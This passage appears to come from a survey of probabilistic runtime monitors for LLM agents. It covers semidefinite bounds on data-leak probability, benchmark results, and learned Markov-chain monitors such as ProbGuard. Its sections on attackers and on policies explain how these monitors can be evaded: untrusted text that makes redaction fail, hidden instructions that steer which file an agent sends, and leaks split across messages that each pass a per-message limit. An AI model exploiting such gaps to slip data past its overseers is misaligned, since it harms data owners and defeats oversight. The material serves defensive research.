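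Deciding whether the worst case reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. The exponential size of the program does not prove this by itself, since there could be a faster method that avoids the program. The problem is in NP because, with n base facts, some optimal solution gives positive probability to at most n + 1 combinations, so it can serve as a short certificate. It is NP-hard by reduction from a version of satisfiability in which every clause must contain both a true and a false literal.

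1. For each variable, create two base facts, "true" and "false", each with probability 1/2.
2. Define a leak as having at least one of the two facts for every variable, and at least one true and one false literal in every clause.
3. If the leak probability is 1, every combination with positive probability has exactly one of the two facts for each variable, so it is a solution.
4. Conversely, reversing every value in a solution gives another solution. Choosing between the two with a fair coin gives each fact probability 1/2 and makes a leak certain.

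Checking that the worst case stays below a limit is therefore coNP-complete. As far as is known, exact counting under independence is harder, so assuming independence does not simplify the exact problem.

To get a fast answer, Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They first split rules with many conditions so that no fact depends directly on more than two others. Each rule then becomes a linear equation, for example

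P(i2) = P(i1) + P(b) − P(i1 and b).

The probabilities go into a symmetric matrix M, which has 28 different entries in the example. M must be positive semidefinite, meaning zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Maximising P(res) under these conditions is a semidefinite program, which standard methods can solve in polynomial time.

| Computation | Difficulty | Relation to the true worst case |
|---|---|---|
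| Exact inference under independence | #P-hard | Can be too low |
| Linear program over all combinations | Exponential size | Equal |
| Semidefinite relaxation | Polynomial size | Equal or higher |

### Why the relaxation never underestimates

The relaxation is sound because every joint distribution allowed in the exact program gives a permitted solution of the relaxation with the same leak probability. In that solution, M contains the distribution's probabilities for single facts and pairs. The rule equations hold because the rules hold in every combination. The diagonal entries equal the single probabilities because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, and zᵀMz cannot be negative because it is the average of a squared quantity. The relaxation's maximum therefore cannot be lower than the exact program's.

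The relaxation's value can be higher because some of the matrices it permits match no real distribution. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do not give this value for the file example, but their printed constraints give about 0.498. These constraints allow P(a and redaction fails) to reach 0.18, although the redaction fails with probability only 0.1. They also allow P(i1 and b) to fall to about −0.118, so the bound becomes 0.18 + 0.2 + 0.118. Requiring each pair's probability to be at least 0 and no more than that of either fact alone lowers the bound to exactly 0.300. Real probabilities always meet this requirement, so the bound stays sound.

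The proof covers the exact maximum, but the solver in the experiments only approximates it, so a monitor needs a small margin of error, as model checkers do.

Users can also declare two facts independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. These conditions involve products of probabilities, which the relaxation replaces with linear bounds. Adding such conditions can lower the worst case but never raise it.

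### Experiments

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the relaxation on 197 traces of shell commands from NL2Bash and 377 tool-use traces from ATBench. The NL2Bash traces never send data anywhere, so the researchers added a final sharing step to each. They generated the detector and redaction probabilities at random. They left out traces with more than 12 base facts and rules in total because the exact linear program would have been too slow.

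They compared the relaxation with three alternatives. The first, Wang and colleagues' tool Praline, computes rough bounds that allow for correlations, then tightens them until they are within a chosen distance of the true bounds. The second draws 10,000 random samples, assuming independence. The third rounds each probability to yes or no, using whichever cutoff performed best.

A call counts as risky if its exact worst case exceeds the limit. The first figure in each cell is the share of risky calls that the method blocked, and the second is the share of blocked calls that were risky.

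| Method | NL2Bash, limit 0.2 | NL2Bash, limit 0.8 | ATBench, limit 0.2 | ATBench, limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% |
| Praline | 100% / 97.9% | 100% / 97.1% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% |
| Sampling under independence | 60.0% / 100% | 63.6% / 100% | 88.4% / 100% | 78.7% / 100% |
| Rounding | 71.6% / 98.6% | 93.9% / 96.9% | 83.5% / 100% | 96.5% / 94.9% |

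The labels come from the exact worst case, not from actual leaks, so any sound method scores 100% on the first figure. The second figure is the informative one, and it shows that the relaxation's bounds were rarely high enough to cause unnecessary blocks on these short traces.

The comparison with sampling overstates the harm done by assuming independence. The sampling method in the table assumed independence, but it also drew each base probability at random from its permitted range. In a later test on NL2Bash, it used the top of each range instead and blocked more of the risky calls: 95.8%, up from 60.0%, at the limit of 0.2, and 93.9%, up from 63.6%, at 0.8. Most of the shortfall at these limits therefore came from the choice of probabilities.

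The relaxation took 221 milliseconds on average on NL2Bash and 303 on ATBench, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for Praline. Praline sometimes reached the 15-second time limit and returned loose bounds. Praline was faster on six of its own tasks, which look for leaks in cryptographic software, taking 330 milliseconds compared with 1,927 for the relaxation. Both classified every query correctly, as judged against the answers Praline gave when run without a time limit.

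Assuming independence can also lead to too many blocks. When the experimenters declared all input files positively correlated, only 60.6% of the sampling method's blocks were justified at the limit of 0.2, compared with 98.2% for the relaxation. The test must have assumed a stronger form of correlation than the published constraint, which requires only that correlations are not negative. Independent facts satisfy that constraint, so under it the true worst case could not be lower than the value calculated by assuming independence.

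Methods that allow for every possible dependence between risks can give very loose bounds on long traces. If an agent merges ten files that are each sensitive with probability 0.1, the probability that the result contains sensitive data could be as high as 1, compared with about 0.65 if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that bounds can approach 1 on long traces even when every initial probability is small. They also had to describe some commands by hand, which they expect to be impossible for agents that write and run their own scripts.

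### When an attacker influences the trace

The calculation allows for any dependence between the base facts, but assumes that tool failures do not depend on what an attacker does. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this assumption could hold if the tools process only trusted inputs or resist manipulation, but they do not test this. The attacker in their model may control instructions and data that reach the agent, and knows the tools, the rules and the failure rates.

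Suppose an attacker gets the sensitive parts of a.txt into a format that the redaction tool always misses. The failure probability is then 1 instead of 0.1, and the leak probability is at least 0.9, but the monitor would still calculate 0.300. It could avoid this underestimate by assuming a failure probability of 1 whenever a tool processes untrusted text, but it would then block this call and many harmless ones.

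An attacker can also exploit the agent's choice of file without affecting any tool. Suppose exactly one of ten files is sensitive, and a detector gives each a probability of 0.1 of being that file. An agent that sends a file at random leaks with probability 0.1. An agent that reads the files and follows a hidden instruction to send the most valuable one may leak every time. The monitor calculates 0.1 in both cases. The error arises because the agent's choice depends on which file is sensitive, and a worst case over the base facts alone does not cover that dependence.

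### From one trace to the whole policy

A policy's overall leak probability is an average over the traces it can produce:

h(π) = Σ_trace Pr_π(trace) · Pr(leak | trace).

If the monitor keeps the leak probability of every complete trace at or below a limit θ, then h(π) ≤ θ for every policy π. This guarantee requires no model of the agent, but it holds only under two conditions.

The base probabilities must remain correct once the trace is known. In the ten-file example they do not, because the choice of file reveals which one is sensitive.

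The query must also cover the whole run. If the monitor checks each message separately, ten messages with a leak probability of 0.1 each would all pass a limit of 0.3, although the probability of at least one leak could be 1. Adding a fact that becomes true when any sent file is sensitive would fix this, but it would also block most messages late in a long run.

A policy can have a low overall leak probability even when the bound on one trace is high. If an agent makes a call with a leak probability of 0.5 in one run out of 100 and sends nothing in the others, its overall leak probability is 0.005. A monitor with a limit of 0.3 would still block that call. Heck and colleagues proved that shields have the same problem.

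A monitor also cannot use the bound to predict what the agent will do next or whether it will finish its task. That requires a model of the agent's behaviour.

### Models learned from the agent's behaviour

*AgentAssay* (2026) argues that nobody can build an explicit PRISM model of a language-model agent, because natural language makes the number of states effectively infinite, so it uses sampling instead. Other projects group situations into a small number of states and estimate the transition probabilities from recorded runs.

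*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that builds an MDP while an agent works and repeatedly checks it with Storm. The developer defines the states, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug" for an agent that repairs software. The actions are the agent's tools, and the transition probabilities are observed frequencies. The paper demonstrates the idea but doesn't measure its effect on safety, and it notes that such monitoring can't prove anything about paths the agent has not taken.

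*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a decision tree learned from traces. The tree splits situations by features that help to predict the agent's next tool, such as whether it has already written a file. In a test on 1,000 normal traces of a file-handling agent and 1,000 altered ones, the program detected unusual trace lengths and proportions of reads and writes, but the check on proportions also raised many false alarms. The program did not yet include the step that would refine the states to correct this.

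Their program reports the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both figures are optimistic. In the direct/review example, the lowest probability of harm is 0, even if the actual agent always acts directly. A high value for the lowest failure probability is a good reason to warn users, but a low value doesn't show that the agent is safe. Guaranteeing safety requires the highest failure probability. Even that would be too low if the model left out a dangerous transition, and this program assigns zero probability to transitions it hasn't observed.

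#### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Pro2Guard* the same year, learns a Markov chain before deployment and uses PRISM to calculate the probability of staying safe from each state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The states record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.

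They add one to the count of every physically possible transition so that unseen ones aren't treated as impossible. If a state has two possible successors and the safe one followed in all ten observations, the unsafe one gets a probability of 1/12, or about 8%.

They tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Monitoring | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe | Completed |
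|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent let it complete far more tasks than stopping it at the same threshold, but allowed more than five times as many unsafe outcomes. Storing the probabilities in advance kept the delay below 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

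They also tested the monitor on a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a violation, it always gave a warning beforehand. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor then flagged every safe drive as dangerous.

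These measured improvements are not guaranteed. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 traces per model, but they calculate that estimating the household probabilities to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000, depending on the task. Even counting unsafe outcomes directly in 30 independent runs would give a margin of error of about 0.25 by Hoeffding's inequality. More traces would not correct a poor choice of states, because a language model's behaviour can depend on earlier parts of its transcript that the states leave out.

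The chain also describes the agent as it behaved without the monitor. Once a warning enters the prompt, the agent may follow a different policy, and the recorded traces do not show that policy's probabilities. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but finds that monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.
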